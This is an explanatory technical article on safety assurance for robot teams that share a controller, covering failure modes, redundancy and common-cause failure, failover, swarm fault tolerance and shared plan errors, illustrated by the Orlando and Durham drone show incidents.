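# Safety assurance for robot teams that share one controller

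## What several robots share when one controller governs them

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that work in the same space or on the same job. Warehouses use these groups to carry shelves and parcels, factories use them to weld and paint, and drone operators fly them in formation. The actions of the robots in a group often depend on one piece of hardware or software, such as a server that assigns routes, a ground station that loads flight paths, or a neural network that computes the motion of every arm in a factory cell. The general term for this is a *shared controller*.

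Safety assurance means finding out how a system could hurt people or damage property, reducing those risks, and collecting evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a single robot, most of this work concerns that machine and its surroundings, but when robots share a controller, one wrong route table or crashed server can affect dozens of them at once. How far a fault spreads depends on what the robots share, which can differ greatly between systems that look alike on video.

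An imaginary warehouse illustrates the differences. It has 50 mobile robots, low wheeled platforms that slide under a shelf, lift it and carry it to a workstation. One *fleet manager*, the central software that assigns tasks and routes, runs on a server in the building and communicates with the robots over one wireless network. Each robot drives its own wheels and has its own obstacle sensors. People walk the same floor, some to pick orders and some to free stuck robots. The warehouse's scale is modest compared with that of Amazon, which announced its one-millionth robot in 2025, in a network of more than 300 sites. Amazon says that one of its models, Proteus, moves heavy carts through open areas where employees work.

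### The control loop

A robot's software runs in a loop. It senses through devices such as a laser scanner, which measures distances, and an encoder, which counts wheel turns. It uses those readings to estimate the robot's position on a map and list nearby obstacles. It then decides on a task, a route or a stop and commands the motors, which act. Their action changes what the sensors measure next, and the loop repeats.

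Different machines can carry out different steps. In the warehouse, robot 17 does its own sensing and estimating. The fleet manager assigns it a shelf to fetch and a route through aisle 4, and the robot's own software decides whether to brake for a person who steps into the aisle. Other designs share more. Ceiling cameras can do the sensing for a whole floor, a common map can feed every robot's estimates, and a central network can issue motor commands directly. The last step can also couple robots. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that when two humanoids carry one object, forces and motion errors from one robot travel through the object and can upset the other's balance.

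Timing limits which computations can run off the robot. In *Helix*, the company Figure describes a humanoid robot in which a large model interprets camera images and spoken-style instructions 7 to 9 times a second, and a smaller network turns its output into upper-body motion 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third network, which sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. A wireless interruption of a tenth of a second would make the large model miss at most one update and the joint controller miss a hundred. Nguyen and colleagues similarly say that planning, learning and software updates can tolerate a trip to a nearby server, while state estimation and balance need fast computation on the robot. A walking robot can fall because of a delay that would only interrupt a wheeled robot's work.

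### Five arrangements

The warehouse uses a fleet manager with onboard control. Amazon Robotics' paper *DeepFleet* (2025) describes such a floor at full scale. It models the floor as a graph of locations and permitted moves, on which robots carry out tasks that "a centralized coordinator" issues. At any moment a robot can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. DeepFleet itself is a set of learned models. Amazon has said that it will coordinate robot movement across the company's warehouses and improve travel time by 10%, but the paper tests only forecasting. The models predicted the next 60 seconds of movement on seven floors that the training data had left out, and the best came within 3.4% of the true share of time that robots lose to one another's traffic. The paper documents the central coordinator well, but it mentions steering a fleet with learned models only as a later use, so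 that role is still mostly something Amazon has promised.

Fleet managers increasingly run robots from several makers at once. VDA 5050, an interface from the German car industry's association, makes this possible. KIT's IFL, the research institute that leads the interface's technical development, explains in *What is the VDA 5050?* that it standardises the orders sent to robots and the feedback returned to the fleet control. Version 3.0, which VDA (2026) released in April, is the first to account for robots that navigate freely. In October, ISO (2026) published ISO 21423, which sets requirements for communication between mobile robots, fleet managers and building equipment such as lifts and alarms. According to its abstract, the final draft excluded safety-related requirements. If the published edition also excludes them, conformity will show that machines can interpret each other's messages,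 but showing that the ordered actions are safe will require separate evidence.

A fleet manager also tends to take on tasks related to routing. A vendor's press release, AZoRobotics' *OpenRobOps Brings Standard-Compliant Fleet Management to the Robotics Community* (2026), lists health data from every robot, live maps, and remote driving with a lock for exclusive control of a robot. Human help may therefore come through the same software as the routes, or through a separate system. Wagner, Toenning and colleagues note in *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050* that the interface has no built-in support for remote driving and that suppliers usually add it robot by robot.

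In the scripted arrangement, someone plans every path before the run. A ground station loads each robot with its own path, and the robots follow these paths against a common clock. Drone light shows are a familiar example, and factory cells with several arms come close. *RoboBallet* (Lai, Go and colleagues, 2025) reports that industry relies on hand-designed trajectories with complex schedules of interlocks, which are signals that keep one arm out of a zone until another has left it. Such a design can take hundreds or thousands of hours, and it must be redone whenever the tasks or surroundings change. During the run, the central controller decides little beyond starting and aborting.

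RoboBallet is meant to replace that manual labour with a *joint policy*, a single learned model that takes in the observations of several robots and outputs actions for all of them. Lai and colleagues represent the cell as a graph whose nodes are robots, tasks and obstacles. Every tenth of a second, the model outputs a target speed for each joint of each arm, or 56 speeds for eight arms with seven joints each. Software outside the learned model caps speeds and accelerations. It also provides part of the protection against collisions by setting an arm's speeds to zero for the step if the commanded motion would make that arm collide.

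The eight-arm cell existed only in simulation. The hardware test used four arms, which followed trajectories that the network had generated beforehand and ordinary software had smoothed. A network stall could not have affected the arms while they were moving. A joint policy is a live shared controller only if its network runs while the robots move, so a safety analyst has to ask about the deployment as well as the model.

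A *copied policy*, which is easy to confuse with a joint one, puts the same learned model on each robot, where it runs on that robot's own observations. In Figure's February 2025 demonstration, two humanoids put away groceries using identical weights (the numbers that training fixes in a neural network), running entirely on onboard processors. They coordinated through prompts, such as an instruction to hand the bag to the robot on the right. In a newer demonstration, Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots make a bed together. The company states that they have no shared planner, no messages between them and no central coordinator, and that each responds to its partner's motion as seen through its own cameras. Both demonstrations come from Figure, with no independent measurement of reliability.

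Two robots with identical weights run separate copies of the same program, like two phones with the same app. Each has its own inputs and internal state, and switching one off doesn't affect the other's computation. But because their weights come from the same training, a defect from that training is present in both. Robots with different bodies can also share a controller. *Embodiment-Aware Generalist Specialist Distillation for Unified Humanoid Whole-Body Control* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one movement controller that was trained for five humanoid models from four makers and tested on four real robots. A buyer who mixes brands for diversity could therefore still end up with the same policy in every robot.

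The fifth arrangement, a distributed swarm, has no central controller and is included for contrast. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, simulates six quadrotors (four-rotor drones) that must stay connected using limited-range radio and cameras with a limited field of view. The thesis treats the group as a graph in which each pair of drones has a link weight that depends on the distance between them and on whether at least one has the other in view. If *A* is the matrix of these weights and *D* is the diagonal matrix of each drone's total weight, then *L* = *D* − *A* is the graph's Laplacian. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is positive exactly when the graph is connected, meaning that a message can get from any drone to any other through some chain of links. Each drone estimates λ₂ from local exchanges, without needing information about the whole group,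 and moves down the gradient of a function based on it to keep λ₂ above a set minimum. The drones still share an operator, who can guide the group through a force-feedback handle.

| Arrangement and example | Position data | Decision | Link | Software version | Human support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet manager with onboard control: Amazon's warehouse floors | Robots report positions to the centre, usually on one map | Tasks and routes shared; braking and steering local | Needed for new orders | One fleet manager; often the same software on each robot | Usually one team for the floor |
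| Ground station with scripted paths: hand-programmed arm cells, drone shows | One common coordinate frame | All paths fixed before the run | Needed to load, start and abort | One script; usually the same path-following software | One crew starts and aborts everything |
| Joint policy: RoboBallet | All robots, tasks and obstacles enter one network | One output moves every robot | Needed at every step, if the network runs live | One running copy | One operator for the cell |
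| Copied policy: Figure's two humanoids | None; each uses its own cameras | None; each runs its own copy | None needed for control | Identical weights | Varies; one team may maintain all |
| Distributed swarm: Bernard's six simulated quadrotors | Exchanged between neighbours | None central; each applies the same rule | Neighbour to neighbour | Usually the same program | One person may guide the group |

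Real fleets fit more than one row of the table. The 50 warehouse robots take routes from one fleet manager, and they probably also run the same obstacle-detection software, which makes them copies of one another in that respect. A server failure would affect the robots through the fleet manager, while a bad software release would affect the same robots through the software each one runs. A backup server would help only with the server failure.

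### Why operators centralise

Traffic is the clearest reason for robots to share a controller. Two robots that meet head-on in a narrow aisle can each wait indefinitely for the other to move. This is called a *deadlock*, and it can also form in a larger ring of robots, each waiting for the next. *DeepFleet* attributes congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves to interactions among hundreds of robots, and says that they delay work if nobody anticipates them. A planner that has all 50 routes can hold one robot back before it enters the aisle, while robots without that information detect the conflict only when they arrive.

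A central planner can also find better plans. If engineers plan for several arms one at a time, each later arm must treat the earlier ones as moving obstacles. A common shortcut blocks off the entire volume that the other arms sweep through, which rules out many good motions. Lai and colleagues plan for all the arms together. In their simulations, sets of 20 tasks took about 7.5 seconds with four arms and about 4.5 seconds with eight, after they had also optimised where the arms stood. They also propose using the planner to handle breakdowns. Today a factory that must keep running has to prepare a separate plan for each arm that might fail, whereas a fast joint planner could compute one when the failure happens. This is a resilience argument for centralising, but they did not test it in an experiment on failed arms.

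The remaining reasons are administrative and matter a lot in practice. With one fleet manager, a technician closes an aisle once and 50 robots avoid it. Orders and feedback pass through one place, so an investigator can compare what the fleet manager ordered with what each robot reported. A regulator or customer who asks which software was running on a given day can get a short answer. The drawback is that a bad edit reaches all the robots as easily as a good one.

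### The case for control on each robot

Bernard gives the standard argument for decentralised control, which is that spreading functions over many simple agents makes a system scalable, flexible and robust to the failure of any one of them. A swarm has no server whose crash would leave every robot without a source of decisions. This argument holds for independent breakdowns, but drones that all run the same control law can still go wrong together if the law has a flaw. Bernard's simulations test whether the group stays connected despite limited sensors, rather than how it copes with failures.

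Research on central systems suggests that much of what a robot needs to know is nearby. Lai and colleagues observe that arms whose reach does not overlap need not coordinate, since they can neither collide nor take each other's tasks. In the DeepFleet tests, a model that used local features, including each robot's 30 nearest neighbours, predicted positions with an average error of 8.7 metres, against 16.1 metres for a model almost nine times its size that had the whole floor as context. The comparison is rough, because the two models were trained on different data and the larger one did better on the timing of loading and unloading. The robots also had a central coordinator assigning their goals. Still, the result suggests that a good part of traffic behaviour could run on local information.

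Accountability is another reason to give each robot its own operating limits and authority over recovery, as *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes. If another robot asks it to open a door, the robot's software may accept, defer, negotiate or refuse. The request cannot relax the robot's limits or override its authority over recovery if something goes wrong midway. The robot first tries to recover by itself, within limits on time and attempts. If that fails, recovery passes to a peer, then to fleet-level software, then to a person. This makes it fairly clear after an incident which unit was in charge of what. The preprint reports that the design contains failures much better than robots whose internal software consists of many separate agents. It does not compare the design with a central fleet manager, and the design still keeps a shared registry of what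 each robot can do.

Decentralised robots still have to work to reach agreement. Nguyen and colleagues list auctions, consensus and priority rules among the alternatives to central assignment. In an auction, robots bid for a task according to the resources they would need to do it. In consensus, they exchange values with neighbours until the values match. A priority rule can easily decide which robot goes first when robots meet in an aisle, but a jam that builds up across three aisles is harder to resolve because no robot can observe the whole jam.

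The disagreement is therefore about which decisions the central controller should make and which each robot should make itself. Routing 50 robots benefits from a view of the whole floor and can usually wait a second, but braking for a person must happen immediately, even when the network is down. A design that routes centrally and brakes on the robot gives each side most of what it wants, provided that the robot's decision to brake actually overrides the route.

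### Faults, failures, hazards and safe states

A *fault* is a defect or abnormal condition in some part of a system, such as a software bug, a worn sensor, or a one-way aisle marked in the wrong direction on the map. A *failure* occurs when a part or a system stops performing a required function. A fault can exist for a long time before it causes a failure. The map error, for example, may have no effect for months, until the fleet manager sends two robots into the aisle from opposite ends.

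A *hazard* is a source or condition that can lead to harm, such as a loaded robot moving fast towards a spot where someone is standing. A failure may create no hazard, as when the fleet manager crashes and all 50 warehouse robots come to a gentle halt. A hazard can also arise without any failure, for example if the fleet manager works exactly to its specification and routes a robot down a corridor that people have started using as a walkway.

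A *safe state* is a condition in which a system's hazards are absent or under control. For a wheeled robot this usually means standing still, but a drone has to land first, and a humanoid falls over if it loses power. A *minimal risk condition* is the state a robot enters to keep risk low when it cannot continue, usually a stop or a landing. Some risk can remain, for example if the robot stops in front of a fire exit and blocks it.

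One fault can affect several robots in different ways. A *single point of failure* is a part whose failure alone stops or endangers the whole team. The fleet manager's server may be one. In a *common-cause failure*, several units fail from one shared cause, so their failures are not independent. This can happen when 50 robots have the same faulty obstacle detector, or when two backup servers have the same bug. *Error propagation* occurs when one part of the system passes a wrong value, plan or message to others that accept it as valid. If robot 17 wrongly reports that it has left aisle 4, the fleet manager may send robot 23 in after it, even though every component that handles the report works as designed.

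Engineers have several defences. *Runtime assurance* uses a monitor to switch from a complex controller to a simpler, checked one before the system breaks a safety limit. A *safety filter* alters a commanded action as little as needed to keep the robot within such a limit. The collision rule in RoboBallet's simulator, which sets an arm's speed to zero, is similar but cruder. *Fault injection* means causing a failure on purpose in a test to find out how the system responds, for instance by unplugging the warehouse's fleet manager at the busiest hour. The results become part of the evidence for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the warehouse, the top claim might be that the robots pose no unacceptable risk to people on the floor, even while the fleet manager or the network is down.

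## What happens when the central controller fails

The warehouse's fleet manager can fail in four ways, and each needs a different check. It can crash and stop sending orders. It can freeze while appearing to work, for example when the route planner is stuck but the process that answers network messages keeps running. It can slow down until its orders arrive too late to be useful. It can also run at full speed but issue wrong orders.

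The standard check is a *heartbeat*, a short message that the controller sends at regular intervals. If several in a row don't arrive, the receiver treats the controller as failed. This detects a crash, but it detects a freeze only if the frozen part is the one that sends the heartbeat. An operating system can send heartbeats for hours while the planner on the same machine is stuck, so it is better to have the planner send them, with a counter that increases after each completed planning cycle. A slow controller often passes the check too, because a message of a few bytes can arrive on time even when 50 routes do not. Expiry times on orders address this by letting robots discard orders that arrive late. Heartbeats can't detect wrong orders, such as ones that send two robots into the same aisle, because a controller that gives wrong orders can still send its messages on time.

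The longer a robot waits before treating a silent controller as dead, the fewer false stops it makes, but the farther it travels before reacting to a real failure. Desai and Punnekkat, in *Safety-oriented flexible design of Autonomous Mobile Robot systems*, describe a factory in which one controller plans paths and schedules for mobile robots, and missing input triggers an emergency stop. They warn that radio interference can delay a signal and stop robots unnecessarily. Suppose the warehouse's controller sends each robot a heartbeat every half second, 1 in 100 goes missing at random, and a robot stops after three misses in a row. A robot moving at 2 metres a second then travels about 3 metres before it reacts to a dead controller, and the fleet has about nine false stops a day. Waiting for five misses cuts the false stops to about one every three years, but the robot travels 5 metres. Interference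 tends to come in bursts, so a real fleet would probably have more false stops than this.

### One controller and 50 robots

Suppose, for illustration, that each of 50 robots fails independently with probability 0.001 in any hour, and that the controller fails with a tenth of that probability, 0.0001. The robots' own faults disable an average of 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 robots an hour, or one every 20 hours. A controller failure disables all 50, so controller failures add an average of 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 robots an hour. This raises expected losses by only a tenth, so a manager who tracked only the average might give the controller little attention.

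The average number of losses does not show how they are grouped. The chance that ten particular robots all fail in the same hour from independent faults, each with probability 0.001, is 10⁻³⁰. There are about 10¹⁰ ways to pick ten robots out of 50, so the chance of ten or more failures is about 10⁻²⁰, and the expected wait is roughly 800,000 times the age of the universe. Including controller failures raises the chance to at least 10⁻⁴, or about once in 14 months of continuous running. It also raises the variance of hourly losses, a measure of how far they stray from the average, from about 0.05 to about 0.30.

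Because the shared controller is a single point of failure, the site should expect within two years an event that independent faults would almost never produce. How bad it is depends on whether the robots can reach a safe state without the controller.

### What a second controller buys

A second server that can take over from the first can reduce the risk of losing control, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the two fail independently. If they do, and each fails with probability 10⁻⁴ an hour, both will fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁸. Two servers in one building, however, may share a power supply, a cooling unit, an administrator and a software update. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in their lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that shared causes can defeat redundancy, and they credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures.

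The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to put a number on the problem. It splits the failure rate λ of each unit into two parts. A share β comes from causes that take out all the redundant units together, and the remaining 1 − β strikes each unit separately. For two controllers over one hour, assuming that technicians repair a failed one within that time,

P(both fail) ≈ βλ + ((1 − β)λ)².

With λ = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.05, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is about 9 × 10⁻⁹, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes. The second controller reduces the risk 20-fold, compared with 10,000-fold if failures were independent. Better servers don't change this reduction much, because it can never exceed a factor of 1/β.

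| Controllers | Shared failures (β) | Chance per hour that none works | Average time between such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 10⁻⁴ | 14 months |
| Two | 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 years |
| Two | 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 110 years |
| Two | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 years |
| Three | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 years |

A third controller adds almost nothing in this model, while cutting β from 5% to 1% brings a further fivefold gain. The third controller adds so little partly because the model assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit. A third server in another building, on a separate power supply, might well survive. More detailed models separately estimate how often one cause disables two units, three units and so on, but they need more failure data than most robot operators have.

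The value of β depends on what the units have in common. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, and lists mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment among the similarities to look for. Two identical servers in one rack, maintained by the same technician, match on all four. Moving one to another room changes only the environment.

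### Why identical software fails together

A software fault can be a common cause of failure in the primary server and its standby, however far apart they are. If a malformed map update crashes the primary, and the standby runs the same program, the standby loads the same update and crashes too. For a fault like this, β, the fraction of failures that affect both servers, is close to 1.

*N-version programming* is meant to avoid the problem. Separate programmers write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and a voter accepts the majority output. The combined system should be much more reliable than a single version if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program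 that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst still succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. A vote among three versions does not protect against an error that two of them share.

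The shared faults came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when the specification called for comparing the angles themselves, which can give a different answer at limited numerical precision. More than one programmer handled only one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. Using programmers from different universities did not prevent shared faults, since in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both.

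Knight and Leveson studied programs of at most 1,004 lines, and they say that their result may not extend to other applications. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, but they do not reject the method. Its supporters countered that a best-practice development process can keep versions independent. Butler and Finelli answer such claims in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can confirm independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

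Low-cost code generation has revived interest in writing several versions of the same program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. According to Shape of Code, agents from five vendors produced 69 implementations in three programming languages. If the Pascal versions had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail on the same test in 6 cases, but this happened in 426. The expected and actual figures were 6 and 424 for Rust, and 57 and 424 for Python. Ron and colleagues still find that groups of versions are more reliable on average than single programs. A robot operator could therefore benefit from a second, separately generated fleet manager, but multiplying the two failure rates would probably underestimate how often both fail at once.

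Two versions can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, in which two programs run on separate processors and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. Comparing outputs can catch a controller that issues wrong orders on time, which a heartbeat cannot. The method would need some changes for a warehouse, because two correct planners may choose different routes for the same robot. The second program could instead check the first one's plan against a few rules, such as never sending two robots into one aisle from opposite ends.

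### Failover, step by step

*Failover* is the handover of control from a failed controller to a standby. It usually begins when the standby misses several heartbeat messages from the primary. The primary may have failed, or it may still be directing robots while a broken cable blocks its messages to the standby. The two servers cannot determine which on their own, so designers can add a third machine and let a server take control only if two of the three agree. If the network splits, only one part can contain two of the three machines, so at most one part can elect a controller.

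The elected standby then has to recover the *state*, which includes each robot's job and position and the current aisle reservations. It may keep a running copy of the primary's records or rebuild them from a log, and either can be a moment out of date. Suppose the primary reserves aisle 4 for robot 17 and crashes a fifth of a second later, before the record reaches the standby. The standby's records still show the aisle as free, so the standby may send robot 23 in from the other end. One remedy is to copy each reservation to the standby before the robot receives it, which delays every order slightly. Another is to hold all new orders after a takeover until every robot has reported its position and current route, but then one robot that doesn't report can keep part of the floor closed until someone finds it.

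The most dangerous outcome is *split brain*, in which two controllers are in charge at once. A primary that froze for 20 seconds may resume and send routes that conflict with the new controller's. The vote does not prevent this, because the old primary was frozen at the time. A common defence is to number the controllers. Each takeover raises the number by one, every order includes it, and a robot rejects any order with a lower number than it has already received. A robot that has not yet heard from the new controller would still obey the old one, so the right to command should also expire. The primary renews this right every few seconds, each order includes its expiry time, and robots ignore orders that arrive after it.

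Orders already under way need a separate rule. In the design by Qin and colleagues, withdrawing authority takes effect at the next request and does not interrupt an action in progress. A fleet with the same rule would let robot 17 finish its current stretch of the old route, and the new controller would have to plan around it.

A failover lasts from the old controller's last valid order to the new controller's first. Suppose the standby waits 2 seconds for heartbeats, the vote takes half a second, and collecting reports from 50 robots takes another 4 seconds. A warehouse robot with 30 seconds of route left would keep driving for all 6.5 seconds. If a policy that controls several arms together, like RoboBallet, were running live and sending joint speeds ten times a second, the arms would miss 65 outputs. They would need a way to stop by themselves long before the standby was ready.

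A takeover can also go wrong. If 1 in 20 takeovers does, the pair of controllers in the earlier example fails an additional 5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. This equals its failure rate from shared causes, so the 20-fold gain drops to 10-fold. It would be a mistake for a site to buy a third server if it has never practised switching to the second.

The standby controller can also be one of the team's own robots. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), one robot acts as the "brain" and another replaces it if it fails. The demonstrations on real robots include the loss of the brain, and further tests on real and simulated robots disable up to two-thirds of the team. In the replacement demonstrations, a remote command disables the chosen robot, which lands on the spot if it is a drone. This reproduces a crash, the easiest of the four controller failures to detect. A brain that froze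 while still transmitting would be a harder test.

Desai and Punnekkat propose reducing the need for failover by moving path planning, collision avoidance and safety functions onto the robots and leaving the controller with policy updates and long-term decisions. A short outage would then matter much less, but their paper is a design proposal without experiments.

### Do swarms get fault tolerance for free?

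A swarm has no central controller that can fail. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini say in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* that a swarm therefore has "no common-mode failure point", and that its fault tolerance "comes for free", without special effort by the designer. By the arithmetic above, this is a substantial advantage because it removes the 10⁻⁴ event.

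Winfield and Nembrini (2005) make the same claim in *Safety in Numbers*, but also provide the best early evidence against taking it too far. They study robots that use short-range radio to stay together while they move towards a beacon and surround it. They analyse how six faults, from failed motors to a total loss of power, affect five behaviours of the swarm. Of the 30 combinations, 15 have no effect, 9 have a minor effect and 6 have a serious one. All six serious cases involve a robot that stops moving while its radio still works. The other robots treat it as a member of the group and stay near it, so it anchors the swarm. A robot that fails completely does the least harm, because the others drive around it.

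Their reliability model shows why numbers don't help here. If p₁ is the probability that a robot has this motor-only failure, p₆ the probability that it fails completely, and *N* the number of robots, the reliability of the swarm is

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ.

The first term is the chance that no robot becomes an anchor, and the second is the chance that all of them fail completely. Adding robots quickly shrinks the second term but also makes an anchor more likely. If each robot has a 0.1 chance of failing completely (p₆) and a 0.001 chance of becoming an anchor (p₁), reliability peaks at three to four robots. Winfield and Nembrini caution readers about the model, which treats a single anchor as the failure of the whole swarm.

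In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield timed how long a swarm of ten small robots heading for an infrared beacon took to get clear of failed robots. Each robot flashes infrared light, and the others steer by the flashes to keep the group together. With no delay from a failure, the swarm would take 328 seconds on average. It took 387 seconds after one complete failure and 453 after two. After one motor-only failure, in which the robot stood still but kept flashing, it took 879 seconds. After two such failures the average was 1,279 seconds, and in four of ten runs the swarm never reached the beacon.

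They then estimate what happens in larger swarms. A bigger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so it takes longer to get clear, at about 88 seconds per robot. They assume that the swarm copes as long as no more than a tenth of its robots have failed, and that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails. A swarm of 40 robots takes about 59 minutes to get clear. On average, 4.6 robots would fail in that time, and the swarm can tolerate four, so its reliability is only about 0.5. With 20 robots it is 0.9. If robots ran for 24 hours on average, a swarm of 70 would have a reliability of 0.9.

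These figures assume that every failure affects only the motors, and they extrapolate from trials with ten robots, as Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge. They expect the counting method to apply to tasks that need several robots to interact, as opposed to work that any one robot could do alone. Warehouse transport is mostly independent work, so an anchored swarm is a poor model of it. But one counterexample is enough to support their main point that swarms are not automatically fault tolerant. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, agrees that adding robots cannot solve the problems that partly failed ones cause.

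The phrase "no common-mode failure point" also needs qualifying, because Winfield and Nembrini's analysis covers only faults in a small number of robots, which they put at under 5% of the swarm, and not a flaw in the program that all the robots share. Winfield and colleagues address design errors separately, as a task that requires careful specification and proof, so even on their account this part of fault tolerance is not automatic.

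Later tests of swarms vary in how severe a failure they impose. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), failed robots drop out completely, and the remaining ones reorganise and largely keep their formation. The paper describes these as representative tests, with no guarantee for the worst case. Complete dropout is close to the failure that Winfield and Nembrini found least harmful. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) offers a more demanding measure, which compares a swarm that still contains *m* failed robots with a healthy swarm that has *m* fewer robots. If the smaller swarm does better, the failed robots are doing active harm.

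A robot that shuts down completely can still obstruct others in a confined space. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, simulated up to 20 robots that collect items while dirt and wear gradually degrade their motors and sensors. In an open arena, motor failures had little effect on the other robots, as advocates of swarms would expect. When the software shut worn robots down where they stood and sent in replacements, the stopped robots became obstacles and could block corridors completely. Sending robots back for maintenance before they failed usually worked better, and in one open-arena test with 20 robots it more than doubled the number of items collected. Most of that gain came from the poor timing of the shutdowns, since the advantage was only 6% over shutdown with ideal fault detection and the best threshold.

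These remedies all depend on noticing that a robot is deteriorating, which is harder without a central controller. O'Keeffe's detector compares each robot's behaviour with the others' and needs at least five robots to work reliably. A working fleet manager that already receives reports from all 50 robots could make the same comparison across the whole floor.

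## How one wrong input or plan reaches every robot

A fleet manager that compares 50 robots can detect one that behaves differently from the rest, but not a mistake that all 50 share. Suppose a technician sets the origin of the warehouse map 2 metres too far east. Every robot then places the edge of the pedestrian walkway 2 metres from the painted line, and their reports are consistent. This is a *coherent error*, in which all the robots are wrong in the same way.

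In an *incoherent error*, robots hold different versions of the map, plan or schedule. Suppose the technician reverses the one-way direction of aisle 4, and the new map reaches every robot except robot 17. Robot 17 then enters from the west and meets robot 31 coming from the east, even though each robot is following its own map correctly.

Incoherent errors, which differ from robot to robot, mostly cause problems between robots, and comparing the robots' versions can expose them. A coherent error shifts the whole team together, so the robots keep their correct positions relative to one another but not relative to walls, machines and people.

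### Why a misplaced plan passes its own checks

A planner's collision check compares the robots' planned positions with one another. Let *xᵢ* be the planned position of robot *i*, and suppose that a wrong heading rotates the whole plan by a rotation *R* and a wrong origin shifts it by *t*. The robot's new position is *xᵢ′* = *Rxᵢ* + *t*, and the distance between any two robots becomes

|*xᵢ′* − *xⱼ′*| = |*R*(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*)| = |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*|.

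A shift applied to the whole plan cancels out when one robot's position is subtracted from another's. A rotation of the whole plan changes the direction of the line between two robots but not its length. So if the correct plan keeps all robots 2 metres apart, the misplaced one does too. Speeds and accelerations also stay the same, so checks on those pass too.

Distances to anything outside the plan do change. A rotation by θ moves a point at distance *r* from the pivot by 2*r* sin(θ/2). A 7-degree rotation therefore moves a point 10 metres from the pivot by about 1.2 metres, and a point 100 metres away by about 12 metres. Someone who checks the alignment close to the pivot may miss the error even when the far edge of the plan is over the spectators.

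A *geofence* is a virtual boundary that makes a drone land or cut its motors when the drone crosses it. It may not help if software computes the fence from the same origin and heading as the flight paths, because an error in either misplaces the fence along with the paths. A drone on a misplaced path is then still inside the fence.

An error in a single robot is much easier to see than one shared by the whole team. In a show of 540 drones at Durham, England, in March 2025, one drone climbed out of formation to 196 metres. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's position and altitude estimates. The estimates wrongly showed a descent, so the drone applied thrust to climb. Comparing it with the other 539 drones would have revealed the error. Its motors cut automatically outside the geofence, but it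 landed 50 metres beyond a safety area that extended 60 metres from the flight area. Even a correctly placed geofence controls only where the motors stop, and the drone may land some distance away.

### The Orlando drone show

The holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 involved both kinds of error. The operator, Sky Elements, planned to fly 500 drones of about 1 kilogram each on paths prepared in advance. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the crew laid out the drones in a grid on a small peninsula. About five did not accept the launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi access points and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before showtime. They then restarted the whole fleet. All but two drones showed green. The crew removed those two, and the countdown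 began.

Nobody had sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths, and the centre of the show was misaligned. The layers of drones rose unevenly at liftoff. Some drones collided as they lit up and changed position and altitude to form their first picture. Many fell, and one struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest.

A drone hit a person at an Orlando drone show, and he needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). The drone had flown for less than a minute. It climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly and then came down, reaching up to 66 miles an hour before it crossed the geofence. At 66 miles an hour, a drone covers 5 metres in less than a fifth of a second. The drone's last recorded speed was about 45 miles an hour.

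The pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the show continue because he judged that pausing it and recovering the others from the air would be more dangerous. The others finished without incident. The preliminary report's count is about 48 drones, including five that probably sank in the lake, so the figure of 43 may exclude those five. The Melbourne drone loss, covered below with human supervision, also depended on a crew's decisions.

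The NTSB's final report, published on 15 September 2026, still gives the rotation as 7 degrees and adds measurements, the history of the wrong fence setting, and a probable cause. Jordan (2026), in *NTSB*, gives the fullest news account of the report.

| Point | Preliminary report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the show | Not completely aligned; no distance given | About 5 metres from the intended place |
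| Heading | Rotated by 7 degrees | Rotated by about 7 degrees |
| Position relative to spectators | Fence too close; no distance given | Show about 18 metres (59 feet) closer |
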